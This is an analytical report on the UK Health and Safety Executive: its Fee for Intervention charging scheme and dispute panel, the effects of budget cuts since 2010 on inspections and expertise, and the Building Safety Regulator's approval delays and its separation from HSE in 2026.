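Martin Temple, then chairman of the manufacturers' organisation EEF, carried out the government's triennial review of HSE, a regular check on whether a public body is still needed. In his January 2014 report, he supported HSE but criticised FFI. He thought that linking HSE's funding to what firms saw as fines endangered its reputation for impartiality. He recommended phasing the scheme out unless the government could break that link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

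Temple also criticised how HSE handled disputes. Firms had complained that HSE was acting as police, prosecutor, judge and jury, and Mondaq reports that the review repeated their concerns. The Mondaq article, by lawyers who had won appeals for clients, nonetheless says the procedure could work.

An independent panel led by Alan Harding, a professor at the University of Liverpool, evaluated FFI later that year and was more favourable. It found that the scheme had moved costs from taxpayers to firms that broke the law, as ministers intended, and found no evidence that the fee had influenced enforcement decisions. The panel saw no better alternative, and the government kept the scheme.

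The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Temple considered how the arrangement appeared to firms and what it might do to HSE over time, while Harding's panel looked for signs that it had already changed inspectors' behaviour. The scheme was less than two years old, too new for a gradual change in inspectors' habits to show. Temple's objection also holds even if every inspector is scrupulous, because a firm that receives a bill cannot see whether the money influenced the decision.

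### The OCS case

In August 2014 an inspector sent a notification of contravention to OCS Group, a facilities management company, and HSE then invoiced the company. OCS denied that there had been a material breach and took the matter to HSE's disputes panel. The panel, made up of two HSE managers and a third member appointed by HSE, found for HSE.

OCS applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. A notification of contravention cannot be appealed to an employment tribunal, so OCS had been able to appeal only to a panel that HSE controlled. OCS argued that this process was not independent, fair or transparent. Mr Justice Kerr allowed the case to proceed, saying it was arguable that HSE was unlawfully "judge in its own cause", according to Kennedys' *FFI scheme*.

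The judge had decided only that the argument deserved a hearing, and HSE settled before it took place. HSE withdrew the notification, paid OCS's legal costs and agreed to review the process and consult on changes, which had to be in place by 1 September 2017 to avoid further court action (Designing Buildings Wiki's *Fee for intervention FFI*). No court has therefore ruled on whether the old panel was lawful, though HSE would have had little reason to pay OCS's costs if it had been confident of winning. Temple, who had criticised the procedure three years earlier, was by then HSE's chair and oversaw the changes.

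A lawyer chairs the new panel, which also has two members with practical experience of managing health and safety. HSE said it was making "sensible changes" after four years of running the scheme, according to Construction Management. Firms also gained the right to see the case against them. Under the 2017 procedure, HSE has 21 days to set out the alleged breach and its evidence, and the firm has another 21 days to reply (Freeths' *Fees for Intervention* (2017)).

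Kennedys, a law firm, objected to the plans because HSE would still choose all the panel's members, and a firm that lost would still pay for the panel's time, while HSE would owe nothing to a firm that won. The first objection is weaker, since public bodies often appoint the people who review their decisions, and an outside lawyer has less reason than an HSE manager to protect a colleague. The unequal costs matter more because they affect who is willing to complain.

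### How disputes have turned out

HSE gave figures for three years to the law firm behind Ashfords' *HSE Report Part Two* (2022).

| | 2018/19 | 2019/20 | 2020/21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 20,015 | 17,641 | 11,051 |
| Share of invoices that firms queried | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Queries that succeeded in full or in part | 305 | 264 | 189 |
| Share of queries that succeeded | 60% | 55% | 52% |
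| Disputes that succeeded in full or in part | 3 | 4 | none heard, because of Covid |

(The Ashfords text gives eight successful disputes, but its own table adds up to seven.)

HSE's own staff decided firms' queries about invoices, and firms were at least partly successful in more than half of them. The panel heard about 105 disputes in the first two years but sided with the firm in only roughly one in fifteen. This must be partly because staff correct the obvious mistakes first, which leaves the panel with the weaker complaints. The numbers cannot show whether the panel is also too ready to believe HSE.

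Disputing a fee is not worthwhile for most firms. If the panel's costs came to £1,000, the joinery workshop would save £1,880 by winning and lose £1,000 by losing. It would need about a 35% chance of success to break even, not counting legal fees. Even a firm that is right on a small point will usually do better to pay the fee.

Some Ashfords clients who strongly disagreed with an inspector paid anyway, because they did not want to upset HSE or thought the system unfair. The low number of challenges is therefore poor evidence that firms agree with their bills. The panel hears a firm in person only in exceptional cases. Ashfords also found that HSE's replies to challenges rarely used the Enforcement Management Model to explain why a breach was material.

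Ashfords suggests making the first independent review free and requiring every notification to explain why the breach is material. A free review would attract more hopeless complaints, but a small deposit, which the panel could return to any firm with a reasonable case, would discourage most of them. Explaining the breach would take HSE little effort, since an inspector who has used the model properly has already worked out why it is material.

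## What the budget cuts after 2010 did to inspection and expertise

Fee for Intervention replaced only a small part of the money that ministers withdrew from HSE. In the October 2010 spending review, the coalition government told HSE to save at least 35% over four years. HSE kept its legal duties, so it could do the same work with fewer people or do less. In March 2011 ministers chose to reduce the work and decided which employers would no longer get routine visits.

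### The workplaces that lost routine inspections

*Good Health and Safety, Good for Everyone* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2011) cut HSE's proactive inspections, which are visits not prompted by an accident or complaint, by a third, or about 11,000 a year. Inspectors would still visit major hazard sites, building sites, waste yards and the more dangerous factories. Unannounced visits would stop in light engineering, textiles, road haulage, docks and council-run schools, which ministers classed as lower risk. They would also stop on farms, in quarries, and in health and social care, where ministers accepted that workers faced real dangers but thought routine inspection did little good.

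For farms, the reasoning is easy to follow, because most are small and scattered, and a farmer who sees an inspector once in 30 years will probably keep working the same way. But the fatal injury rate in agriculture is more than 20 times the average for all industries, according to FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate*, and 22 workers died in 2025/26, half of them over 65. HSE agriculture inspector Wayne Owen said that many such deaths result from risks that farmers could and should control. HSE has since gone back to inspecting some farms.

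Schools and hospitals looked safe mainly because few people die in accidents there. Ingham (2026) reports in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* that in 2025/26 the rate of work-related illness was highest in public administration and defence, at 5,280 cases per 100,000 workers, followed by health and social work at 5,120 and education at 4,710. Much of that illness is stress, which inspectors rarely dealt with in 2011, so keeping the old inspections might not have prevented it.

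In 2024/25 HSE checked how 303 schools were managing asbestos in their buildings. England alone has about 24,000 schools, so checking them all at that pace would take about 80 years. About one in ten of the schools and council premises that inspectors visited had failings serious enough for an improvement notice.

### Less money for more duties

HSE's government grant fell from around £230 million in 2009/10 to around £130 million ten years later. By 2024/25 it had recovered to £206 million, but prices had risen by about half since 2009/10, so the grant was still worth roughly two-fifths less.

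HSE attributes the growth in its spending since 2020/21 mainly to two new responsibilities, the Building Safety Regulator and chemicals regulation that the European Union used to carry out. The table gives HSE's spending in those years, with a rough conversion to 2024/25 prices based on consumer price inflation.

| Year | Total spending (£m) | In 2024/25 prices (£m) | Staff costs (£m) | In 2024/25 prices (£m) |
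|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 245 | about 300 | 157 | about 190 |
| 2021/22 | 270 | about 320 | 170 | about 200 |
| 2022/23 | 261 | about 280 | 170 | about 180 |
| 2023/24 | 313 | about 320 | 192 | about 200 |
| 2024/25 | 310 | 310 | 200 | 200 |

HSE's total spending rose by 27% in cash but only by a few per cent after inflation. Since some of that money went on building a new regulator, HSE probably spent less in real terms on regulating factories, farms and building sites in 2024/25 than four years earlier.

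Comparisons over a longer period are harder, because HSE's duties and the way it counts its work have changed several times.

| Change | Date | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must report injuries that cause more than seven days' absence, where the limit had been three | April 2012 | Fewer reported injuries for the same number of accidents |
| Nuclear staff leave for ONR | April 2014 | More than 400 fewer staff, but little change in the grant, because operators paid nearly all the cost |
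| HSE takes over chemicals work from the EU | January 2021 | More staff and a larger grant |
| HSE sets up the Building Safety Regulator, then loses it | to January 2026 | More staff, grant and fees, followed by a sudden drop |
| HSE counts planned inspections of major hazard sites separately from its annual target | current practice | Any total that includes them looks larger |

HSE had roughly 3,700 staff in 2010, or about 3,300 without the nuclear staff. It had 2,986 in 2024/25, but that total includes several hundred people working on building safety, so the number doing its other work fell by more than the totals show.

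### Fewer visits and fewer trials

The 2011 policy called for 11,000 fewer inspections a year, a cut of a third, which implies that HSE had been making about 33,000 proactive visits a year. It reported more than 16,900 inspections in 2021/22 and over 13,200 in 2024/25, against a plan of 14,000 proactive ones. Even allowing for differences in counting, by 2024/25 inspectors were making fewer than half as many visits as before the cuts, a larger fall than the policy had called for.

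Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees. If HSE is responsible for even half of them, 14,000 inspections a year amount to one visit to each every 50 years. In 1972 the Factory Inspectorate aimed for one every four years.

HSE gave two reasons for missing its plan in 2024/25. Inspectors spent more time than expected on training, and inspections that focused on health took slightly longer when they found a breach. Both are reasonable. A visit that checks a workshop's dust, noise and lifting is worth more than one that checks only the guards on its saws, but each counts as one inspection.

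The number of inspections recovered to 14,927 in 2025/26, according to provisional figures that HSE published in April 2026. Bridges gives 14,997, from the later annual report, and describes them all as inspections of health risks. In the provisional figures, however, 11,764 of the inspections were part of the health programme.

More than a third of the year's inspections took place in the last three months. Inspectors completed 3,018 between October and December, well short of the plan, and 5,311 between January and March. HSE may have had more trained inspectors by the new year. But a rush before a deadline also encourages short visits to easy sites, and managers have no reason to object when the target counts visits.

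Prosecutions also fell, from about 500 in 2017/18 to 248 in 2023/24 and 246 in 2024/25, before rising to 265 in 2025/26. A case can take four years to reach sentence, so some recent trials resulted from visits made during the pandemic. The recovery in inspections will take years to affect the number of trials, if it does at all.

### How HSE lost expertise

HSE's capacity can fall even when its headcount stays the same, because new inspectors train for about two years and experienced colleagues have to supervise them during that time.

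Suppose a group of 100 inspectors loses ten people a year and replaces them all. Training takes two years, so 20 of the 100 are trainees at any time. If each trainee does a third of a full inspector's work and takes up 15% of an experienced colleague's time, the group does the work of about 84 trained inspectors. If 20 people leave each year, 40 of the group are trainees and the output drops to about 67, a loss of about a fifth even though every vacancy has been filled.

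HSE mainly blamed this kind of turnover for the shortfall in its fees from chemical sites. In its 2024/25 accounts, HSE also reported that it was still having difficulty recruiting specialists. It rated the potential impact of having too little money to carry out its strategy as major, when it was willing to tolerate only a moderate impact.

Specialists are harder to replace than general inspectors. A process safety engineer who can judge an oil platform's safety case has usually worked in the industry for years and can earn more by going back to it. HSE's Employment Medical Advisory Service had dozens of occupational doctors in the early 1990s and only a handful by the mid-2010s. The loss matters more now that HSE directs most of its inspections at health. An inspector can see that a firm tests its workers' lungs, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether the tests are any use.

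Prospect, the union for HSE's inspectors and scientists, argued in *HSE under pressure* (2023) that budget cuts and new duties had together stretched the organisation too far. Prospect negotiates its members' pay, so it has an interest in saying this, but HSE describes much the same problem in its own account of its risks.

HSE has tried to fix its recruitment problems. In June 2024 it replaced 59 pay ranges with 17, grouped by profession, so that it can pay people in similar jobs closer to the market rate wherever in HSE they work. It is replacing its single training programme for inspectors with several shorter routes, which give recruits credit for what they already know. The share of recruitment campaigns that succeeded rose from 50% to 86% in 2024/25 and, according to HSE, to 92% the year after.

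Those percentages slightly overstate the progress, because HSE filled 39.5% of its 2024/25 recruitment campaigns from its own staff, leaving vacancies in other teams. Hiring still took 15.7 weeks on average in 2025/26, slightly longer than the target.

### The pandemic as a test of spare capacity

Covid-19 required HSE to check a new hazard in almost every workplace at once. In spring 2020 it paused its routine inspections of construction and manufacturing. In May the government gave it up to £14 million extra for call handlers, inspectors and equipment, about a seventh of the amount by which its annual grant had fallen since 2009/10.

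The money came too late for HSE to train new inspectors, who would not have finished their training until 2022. HSE instead hired contractors, who telephoned employers and visited premises with a list of questions about distancing, cleaning and ventilation. They carried out well over 100,000 spot checks and passed the worrying cases to HSE's inspectors. This was a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the contractors had none of the inspectors' powers, and an employer could easily claim over the telephone to be following the rules when it wasn't.

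HSE's caution over Covid came partly from a decision that a larger staff would not have changed. It told inspectors to grade the disease's health effects as "significant" rather than "serious", a higher category in its enforcement guidance. Since a prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, the grading steered inspectors towards improvement notices and advice. Unions objected that a disease killing thousands of people a week was plainly serious. HSE's view was that most working-age people who caught it would recover.

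An organisation with some slack can respond to a pandemic by postponing training and routine visits for a few months and putting its experts on the emergency. It doesn't need thousands of idle inspectors, which no government would pay for. By 2020 HSE had already cut many of the visits it could have postponed.

### Whether the cuts cost lives

Worker deaths kept falling after the cuts, and critics who say the cuts killed people have to explain why. rradar's *Workplace Safety in Focus* gives 495 deaths in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26. The 2025/26 total is provisional until July 2027, but it is the lowest on record outside the pandemic years.

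Deaths fell by about 3.3% a year from 1981 to 2005/06 and by about 2.7% a year since then. At the earlier rate there would have been about 111 deaths in 2025/26, 15 fewer than there were. The critics can point to this slowdown, but it is a weak argument because part of the earlier fall came from the closure of mines, steelworks and shipyards, which could not be repeated.

The construction industry doesn't fit the critics' account well either. Its fatal injury rate has flattened in recent years, according to The Construction Index's *Falls lead fatal injury causes in HSE figures*, even though it kept its routine inspections under the 2011 policy. Other causes were evidently at work, unless the remaining visits had become less effective.

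Several things move the national total without any help from inspectors.

- **Chance.** With about 126 deaths a year, random variation alone will shift the total by more than 11 in roughly one year out of three. Construction had 25 deaths in 2025/26 against a five-year average of 37, and nobody can tell yet how much of that was luck.
- **Industry mix.** The average rate is about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 workers and the rate on farms is about 8. If 50,000 people leave farming for average jobs, three or four fewer will die each year, even if every farm and office stays exactly as dangerous as before.
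- **Age.** Workers aged 60 and over were 12% of the workforce in 2025/26 but 32% of the deaths, according to Mondaq's *Health And Safety In An Ageing Workforce*. As more people work into their late sixties, deaths will tend to rise, which hides some of the improvement in safety.

Another problem with injury figures is that they depend on someone reporting the injury. In 2025/26 employers notified HSE of 58,298 non-fatal injuries to their employees, while 688,000 workers told the national Labour Force Survey that they had been hurt at work. Much of the gap is legitimate, because employers don't have to report minor injuries. In April 2026 HSE nonetheless called under-reporting and over-reporting a longstanding challenge, and consulted until the end of June on a simpler form. Employers who are careless about safety are probably also careless about paperwork, so the workplaces that most need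 inspecting are likely to have the least complete reports.

Diseases take even longer to appear in the figures. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually develops decades after exposure. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, according to the British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities HSE statistics show*. That fall reflects how people worked in the 1970s and 1980s, not the cuts. If a lack of visits since 2011 has let more builders breathe asbestos dust, most of them will not fall ill until the 2040s or later.

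Illness that workers report themselves appears sooner, but the trend is unclear. The total was 1.7 million in 2023/24, 1.9 million in 2024/25 and 1.8 million in 2025/26, all above the level before the pandemic. It rises or falls depending on which two years are compared, and with a sample survey a change of 100,000 may be partly chance. Stress, depression and anxiety made up 49% of the latest total (HSE). More people may now attribute such illness to their work.

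### What one inspection achieves

Experiments give better evidence than national totals. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of the claims fell by 26% more. Because the selection was random, the difference is unlikely to result from inspectors choosing firms that were about to improve anyway.

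The estimate below gives a rough idea of what the 11,000 inspections that ministers cut in 2011 might have achieved if they had the same effect. It assumes that each workplace has 50 workers and an average British injury rate of 1,870 per 100,000, and that the effect of a visit lasts four years. The cost of an inspection is 11 hours at HSE's current rate of £188 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
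|---|---|---|
| Injuries expected at one workplace | 50 × 0.0187 | 0.94 a year |
| Injuries prevented by one visit | 0.94 × 9.4% × 4 years | 0.35 |
| Injuries prevented by 11,000 visits | 11,000 × 0.35 | about 3,900 a year |
| Value, at about £10,000 an injury | 3,900 × £10,000 | about £39 million a year |
| Cost of the visits | 11,000 × 11 × £188 | about £23 million a year |

The £10,000 comes from dividing the £6.9 billion annual cost of workplace injuries, which Ingham reports from HSE's estimates, by the 688,000 people hurt.

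By the same method, the visits would prevent less than one death a year. Random variation in the annual total is far larger than that, so the cuts could have led to several deaths over a decade without visibly affecting the statistics. The falling death toll therefore does not prove that the cuts were harmless.

The estimate also gives ministers some support. If the average workplace had fewer than about 30 workers, the visits would have cost more than they saved. The case for the 2011 decision is stronger because injury rates in light engineering and schools are lower than in the Californian firms, and because the table leaves out employers' compliance costs.

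On the other hand, it leaves out diseases and counts only the firms that inspectors visit. Some employers fix their machines because an inspector might come. Ministers removed that incentive from whole industries when they announced an end to routine visits there, and nobody has measured the effect.

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties, and little sign of an effect when they do not. Most of the studies came from North America, where inspectors can fine firms directly. HSE's inspectors cannot, but the finding is still a reason not to replace notices with advice.

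### Whether better targeting made up for the cuts

HSE and ministers defend the smaller inspection programme by arguing that inspectors now go where they are most likely to find danger. In 2024/25 HSE handled over 25,000 concerns from the public and carried out more than 2,700 inspections after receiving intelligence. The principle is sound, because if half of all serious breaches occur in a tenth of workplaces, and HSE can identify that tenth, 14,000 visits to those workplaces will find more breaches than 33,000 random ones.

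That tenth is hard to find. Complaints come from workers who recognise a hazard and dare to report it, which excludes many of the people at greatest risk, such as migrants in small worktop shops. Past accidents are a poor guide to diseases that take years to develop. Rory O'Neill and other campaigners also point to the fall in enforcement. If inspectors were choosing worse workplaces, they should be serving more notices per visit, but they served about 33 per 100 inspections in 2024/25 and 32 the year after. However, inspectors had also moved towards health risks, where breaches can be harder to prove than a missing machine guard.

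Better computer systems are supposed to help inspectors choose what to inspect. HSE began testing a new inspection and enforcement system with 100 frontline staff in November 2024 and planned to extend it to the whole inspection division. But the budget limits technology as well as staffing. In January 2025 HSE paused a digital service for pesticide approvals because it lacked the people to build it, and that year half of its projects were rated red, against a target of no more than a fifth.

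HSE has not measured whether its targeting works. For more than a decade ministers justified fewer visits by saying that they were better ones, but in its 2024/25 accounts HSE said that it still needed to develop a way to measure the effect of its activity on ill health. It could test its targeting by inspecting 500 randomly chosen workplaces each year, fewer than 4% of its inspections, and comparing the results with those from the sites it selected. If the selected sites were no worse, the targeting would have failed. Random selection would also make visits possible again in the industries that ministers took off the list in 2011.

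## The Building Safety Regulator, set up in HSE after Grenfell and removed in 2026

In October 2023 HSE, which was already struggling to recruit specialists, became the building control authority for every high-rise block of flats in England. A new division, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR), had to approve each design before work could begin. The law allowed 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but by the summer of 2025 the median decision took 43 weeks. On 27 January 2026 ministers moved BSR out of HSE into a separate body under the housing department.

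### What the Grenfell Tower fire exposed

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread to the outside wall and climbed to the roof. It killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower with combustible cladding and insulation.

The refurbishment had been through building control, in which someone other than the builder checks that work meets the Building Regulations. Developers could choose between the council's officers and a private firm. Lady Taylor of Bolton, who chairs the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, told peers that this created a commercial incentive not to regulate too strongly, according to Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The council owned Grenfell Tower and its own officers checked the work, so the choice of a private firm was not the immediate problem there. But councils competed with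 private firms for other work and could lose customers by being strict.

Developers could also start building before anyone had approved the plans, and change critical features later. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE until 2016, reviewed the system for the government. Her 2018 report found that firms did not know the rules or did not care about them, that nobody was clear who was responsible for what, and that regulators had weak powers. She wanted a "hard stop" before construction, to make firms put more work and money into detailed plans. She proposed that council building control, the fire services and HSE make the decisions together as a joint authority, starting with residential buildings of ten storeys or more.

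Ministers decided in January 2020 to put a new regulator inside HSE. HSE already ran permissioning regimes for oil platforms and chemical sites, while a new body would have needed its own managers, lawyers and payroll before it could examine any buildings. However, HSE's inspectors protected the workers who built towers and had never judged whether a finished tower was safe to live in.

Nobody reviewed the choice of HSE as BSR's host in the early years. The terms of reference for Gill Weeks's 2023 UK government review excluded it. She found that BSR's governance arrangements were complex and had proved difficult for HSE and others to manage, and she recommended a period of stability.

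### The buildings and the three gateways

Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a higher-risk building is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contains at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during building work, but not once they are in use, because other regulators already oversee them (The Legal 500, *Higher Risk Buildings And Gateway 3*, 2026).

A project must pass three approval points, called gateways. The first is planning permission. Since August 2021 councils have had to seek advice on the fire safety of tall residential developments, though they decide how much weight to give it. In written evidence to the Lords committee in September 2025, the Building Safety Regulator said that HSE objected to 57% of these applications in 2022 and 17% in 2024. Most of the early objections concerned towers with a single staircase too close to car parks or refuse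 stores. Designs improved partly because national guidance began to expect two staircases.

Gateway 2 is Hackitt's hard stop, and starting work without approval is illegal. The applicant must send full plans and the documents required by regulations to show that the building will meet every relevant standard, from structure and fire safety to noise and electrical wiring. The client must also show a sound process for choosing competent people, and the principal designer and principal contractor must show how they will plan, manage and monitor the work. Builders can still change the design later, but they have to assess the effect of each change first.

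At gateway 3 BSR checks the finished work, and nobody may move into a new tower until it issues a completion certificate. In one block nearly finished under the old system, a London Fire Brigade engineer found several failures in the fire safety systems. BSR refused approval until the developer fixed them.

The 2022 Act left the technical standards largely unchanged. These standards set legal goals, and official guidance describes common ways to meet them, but following the guidance does not guarantee that a design will comply. Developers now had to prove compliance in advance, to a regulator they had not chosen.

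BSR also assesses how owners manage the risks in occupied blocks. By 29 August 2025 it had decided 346 cases and refused 268, often because the owner had not properly assessed the danger of fire or structural failure. The register listed 13,075 buildings, and BSR aimed to assess the existing ones within five years. At the pace of those first eight months, it would take about 25 years.

### How long approval took

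The table shows the results for new buildings at gateway 2. The 2025 row comes from Housing Today (2026) and the March row from BSR, which gave figures only for its new in-house team. The August row comes from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* (2026), the October row from BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), and the last row from BSR's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

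| Period | Median time to approve | Share of decisions that were approvals |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks | 39% |
| 12 weeks to 29 March 2026 | 22 weeks | 61% |
| 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 | 22 weeks | 91% |
| 12 weeks to 5 October 2026 | 23 weeks | 96% |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 95% |

Decisions on work to existing buildings have a shorter deadline of eight weeks but take longer. In the 12 weeks to 1 November, the median was 32 weeks for remediation, which mostly means replacing dangerous cladding, and 30 weeks for internal works. Delays to remediation leave people living in flats known to be unsafe.

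Across all types of work, approvals rose from 67% of decisions in the 12 weeks to 29 March to 92% in the 12 weeks to 1 November. These percentages make both the regulator and the industry look more successful than they were, because they leave out applications that BSR rejected as incomplete and those that applicants withdrew. Between 11 May and 1 August 2026, BSR made 340 decisions and approved 82%, but another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors. Counting those, about 44% of the applications that reached an outcome were approved. The share was 68% for new buildings and only 30% for internal works. Some applicants later resubmitted improved applications, so the share of projects that eventually succeed must be higher.

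The queue has not shrunk overall. BSR had 152 live applications for new buildings on 1 October 2025, 146 at the end of March 2026 and 183 in early November 2026. Part of the rise since March came from developers hurrying to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October 2026. They submitted 64 applications in September, compared with 17 in July.

The queue for internal works has a more persistent cause. At the recent average of 39 applications a week, about 312 would be open at any one time if each took eight weeks, but 1,116 were open in early November.

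In *Beyond the BSR blame game*, Damien Sharkey, managing director of the developer HUB, reports that construction firms put the cost of delay at £49,000 a week. At that rate, waiting 43 weeks instead of 12 would cost about £1.5 million. The estimate comes from the industry, and Sharkey was arguing for changes that would help his company, but the figure explains why some developers stopped applying to build towers.

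### Borrowed teams and too few inspectors

HSE designed the approval system to rely on other organisations. For each application, BSR assembled a team that usually included a building inspector from a council or private firm, a fire safety officer from the local fire service and a structural engineer. This resembled the joint authority that Hackitt had proposed, and was meant to make good use of scarce experts. But the experts had other jobs, and BSR took five to six weeks on average to bring a team together. That left at most seven weeks to examine a new tower, and two or three to examine work on an existing one. Each request for missing information could add several weeks.

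HSE's forecasts were also wrong. It had expected its partners to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff did most of it. Each case took longer than planned, and applications for work on existing buildings exceeded the forecast.

Any regulator would have struggled with the shortage of specialists. At first only class 3 inspectors, the grade qualified for complex buildings, could assess high-rise work. Andy Roe, who became chair of BSR's shadow board in 2025, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the country had about 650 of them, some 200 of whom were in senior management (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). BSR has since allowed class 2 inspectors to assess simpler work in high-rise blocks. BSR did not think higher pay would solve the shortage, because it would mostly attract people from the councils and fire services that BSR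 depended on.

BSR's other duties made the shortage worse for a time. It had to register building inspectors and test their competence, and industry leaders believe that many left the profession rather than go through this. One private building control firm, AIS, collapsed in May 2024 and another, Assent, failed to register. BSR suddenly had to take over 50 partly built or nearly finished blocks, without access to years of records on how contractors had built them. The reform was meant to raise standards, but ministers had started the new approval system and the new register within about six months of each other.

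### Poor applications and unclear requirements

BSR blamed applicants for much of the delay. It told the committee it had rejected 40% of gateway 2 applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information the law requires. In *Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us*, BSR's deputy director, Tim Galloway, gave Apps examples of more serious failures. Some applicants could not show that the foundations would hold the building up. In another case, the applicant's own analysis showed the smoke control system pushing smoke into the escape routes. Some plans to replace cladding did not show that the new panels were any less combustible than the old ones.

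Developers replied that they did not know what the regulator wanted. The committee largely agreed, and Lady Taylor said it was unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a standard without knowing how the regulator would assess it. BSR accepted part of the criticism. The detailed regulations had come about 12 months later than planned, so its guidance on applications was also late. Some applicants complained that different teams made inconsistent decisions, and developers had no routine meeting at which to agree in advance what to submit.

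Poor guidance may explain why a document was missing or in the wrong form, but not an escape route full of smoke, which any competent fire engineer should have noticed. Hackitt acknowledged the lack of capacity at a conference but attributed much of the delay to poor applications, according to Inside Housing's *Capacity must increase at Building Safety Regulator as delays ‘causing real problems’*.

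BSR's computer systems added to the difficulties. Applicants had trouble using its online portal, as did partner organisations in getting paid for their work. Roe told the committee that the digital service still needed to improve. Nobody has estimated how many weeks of delay it caused.

### Asking for too much, too early

The approval rules created some of BSR's work. Before the reform, developers could settle important details after construction had begun, but the new system required almost the whole design at the start. Lady Taylor said BSR had "overcorrected". Leaseholders also had to seek approval for home renovations and other small jobs, which took up inspectors BSR needed for dangerous buildings. Internal refurbishment accounted for 54% of gateway 2 decisions in the latest figures.

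In December 2025 BSR began to accept staged applications for single towers. A developer can now get approval for the groundworks and foundations, start digging, and submit the rest of the design later. Inside Housing's *BSR to allow ‘staged applications’ for all higher-risk buildings* (2025) quotes a warning from the National Federation of Builders that moving too fast could cause defects or rework. Another risk is that a developer who has poured the foundations has more to lose from a refusal, and will press harder against one. Nuclear regulators accept that risk when they use hold points, but they deal with a handful of large operators whose staff they know well.

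Ministers have also proposed lighter rules for telecoms equipment, minor work inside flats and the replacement of fire doors. The aim was to free BSR's experts for the most complex work, according to the statement on the UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026) page. These changes are among the more promising remedies because they would reduce the queue without more inspectors. Fire doors need care, however, since a badly fitted one can let smoke into a building's only staircase.

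### New leaders and an in-house team

On 30 June 2025 the government announced that BSR would leave HSE. Norris (2025), then a junior housing minister, told MPs that Andy Roe would chair a shadow board, Charlie Pugsley would become chief executive, and BSR would recruit more than 100 staff by the end of the year. Roe and Pugsley came from the London Fire Brigade and had been at Grenfell on the night of the fire.

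The most important change was the Innovation Unit, which opened on 4 August 2025 to handle new buildings. BSR brought building inspectors and engineers directly into the unit, some through temporary labour contracts, so cases no longer had to wait for a borrowed team. Roe compared the old arrangement to managing a football team without choosing the players. The unit aimed to decide each case within 65 days.

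Meanwhile BSR worked through the old cases. Roe told the committee in October that 91 remained, covering about 33,000 homes, and that he expected to clear nearly all of them by Christmas. On 20 January there were 29 left, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026). The number had fallen to three by 25 February.

BSR sent remediation and refurbishment applications in batches of 20 to 40 to large engineering firms, with its own staff supervising. By May 2026 it had sent out 758 refurbishment cases and decided 82, at a median of 11 weeks, according to Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026). Firms of that size are likely to work for developers too, so the arrangement needs rules on conflicts of interest. It is still safer than the old system because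 the regulator, rather than the developer, chooses the firm.

### Did the move make decisions faster?

The House of Lords committee published its report on 11 December 2025. It called the delays unacceptable but worried that reorganisation would distract BSR from reducing them. It recommended delaying the planned single construction regulator until BSR met its statutory deadlines. Philip White, who had run BSR inside HSE, had also warned the committee about the disruption of leaving HSE.

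Four days later Lord Young of Cookham asked in the Lords why ministers were going ahead with the move. The minister replied that the Grenfell inquiry's recommendations needed prompt action, that a separate body would give BSR a dedicated focus, and that BSR's performance had been improving since August, according to Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025). That improvement could equally have been a reason to leave BSR where it was.

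Decisions on new buildings became faster before BSR left HSE. A project approved in the first quarter of 2026 after 22 weeks must have applied between August and October 2025, when BSR was still part of HSE. Since then the median has fallen by only two weeks.

The 22-week median in March was a better guide to decision times than the minister's claim that the Innovation Unit had cut them by at least 20 weeks from a peak of 38. The unit was only 19 weeks old when she said this, so no application decided since it opened could have taken longer than that if it had also arrived since then, and the slow ones had not yet been decided.

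BSR's handling of remediation applications improved after the move, though not at once. The median approval time rose from 36 to 46 weeks in the spring, according to NFRC (2026), the roofing contractors' federation. This may not mean that BSR was working more slowly, because deciding very old cases raises the median for the period in which they are decided. BSR introduced an improvement plan in April, and by the summer the median had dropped to 34 weeks. The number of undecided remediation applications from 2024 fell from 42 at the start of 2026 to five by November.

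It is hard to credit the move out of HSE with either improvement, because in-house teams, outside engineers and better guidance had all begun while BSR was part of HSE, and most staff did not formally change employer until June 2026. By November the new body had not met its 12-week deadline.

### More approvals and no test yet of safety

In just over a year, the approval rate for new buildings rose from 39% to 95%. Applicants may have learned what to submit, and BSR now talks to them more during the process. BSR may also have become more lenient. The published figures cannot separate these explanations because they record decisions, not the quality of the designs.

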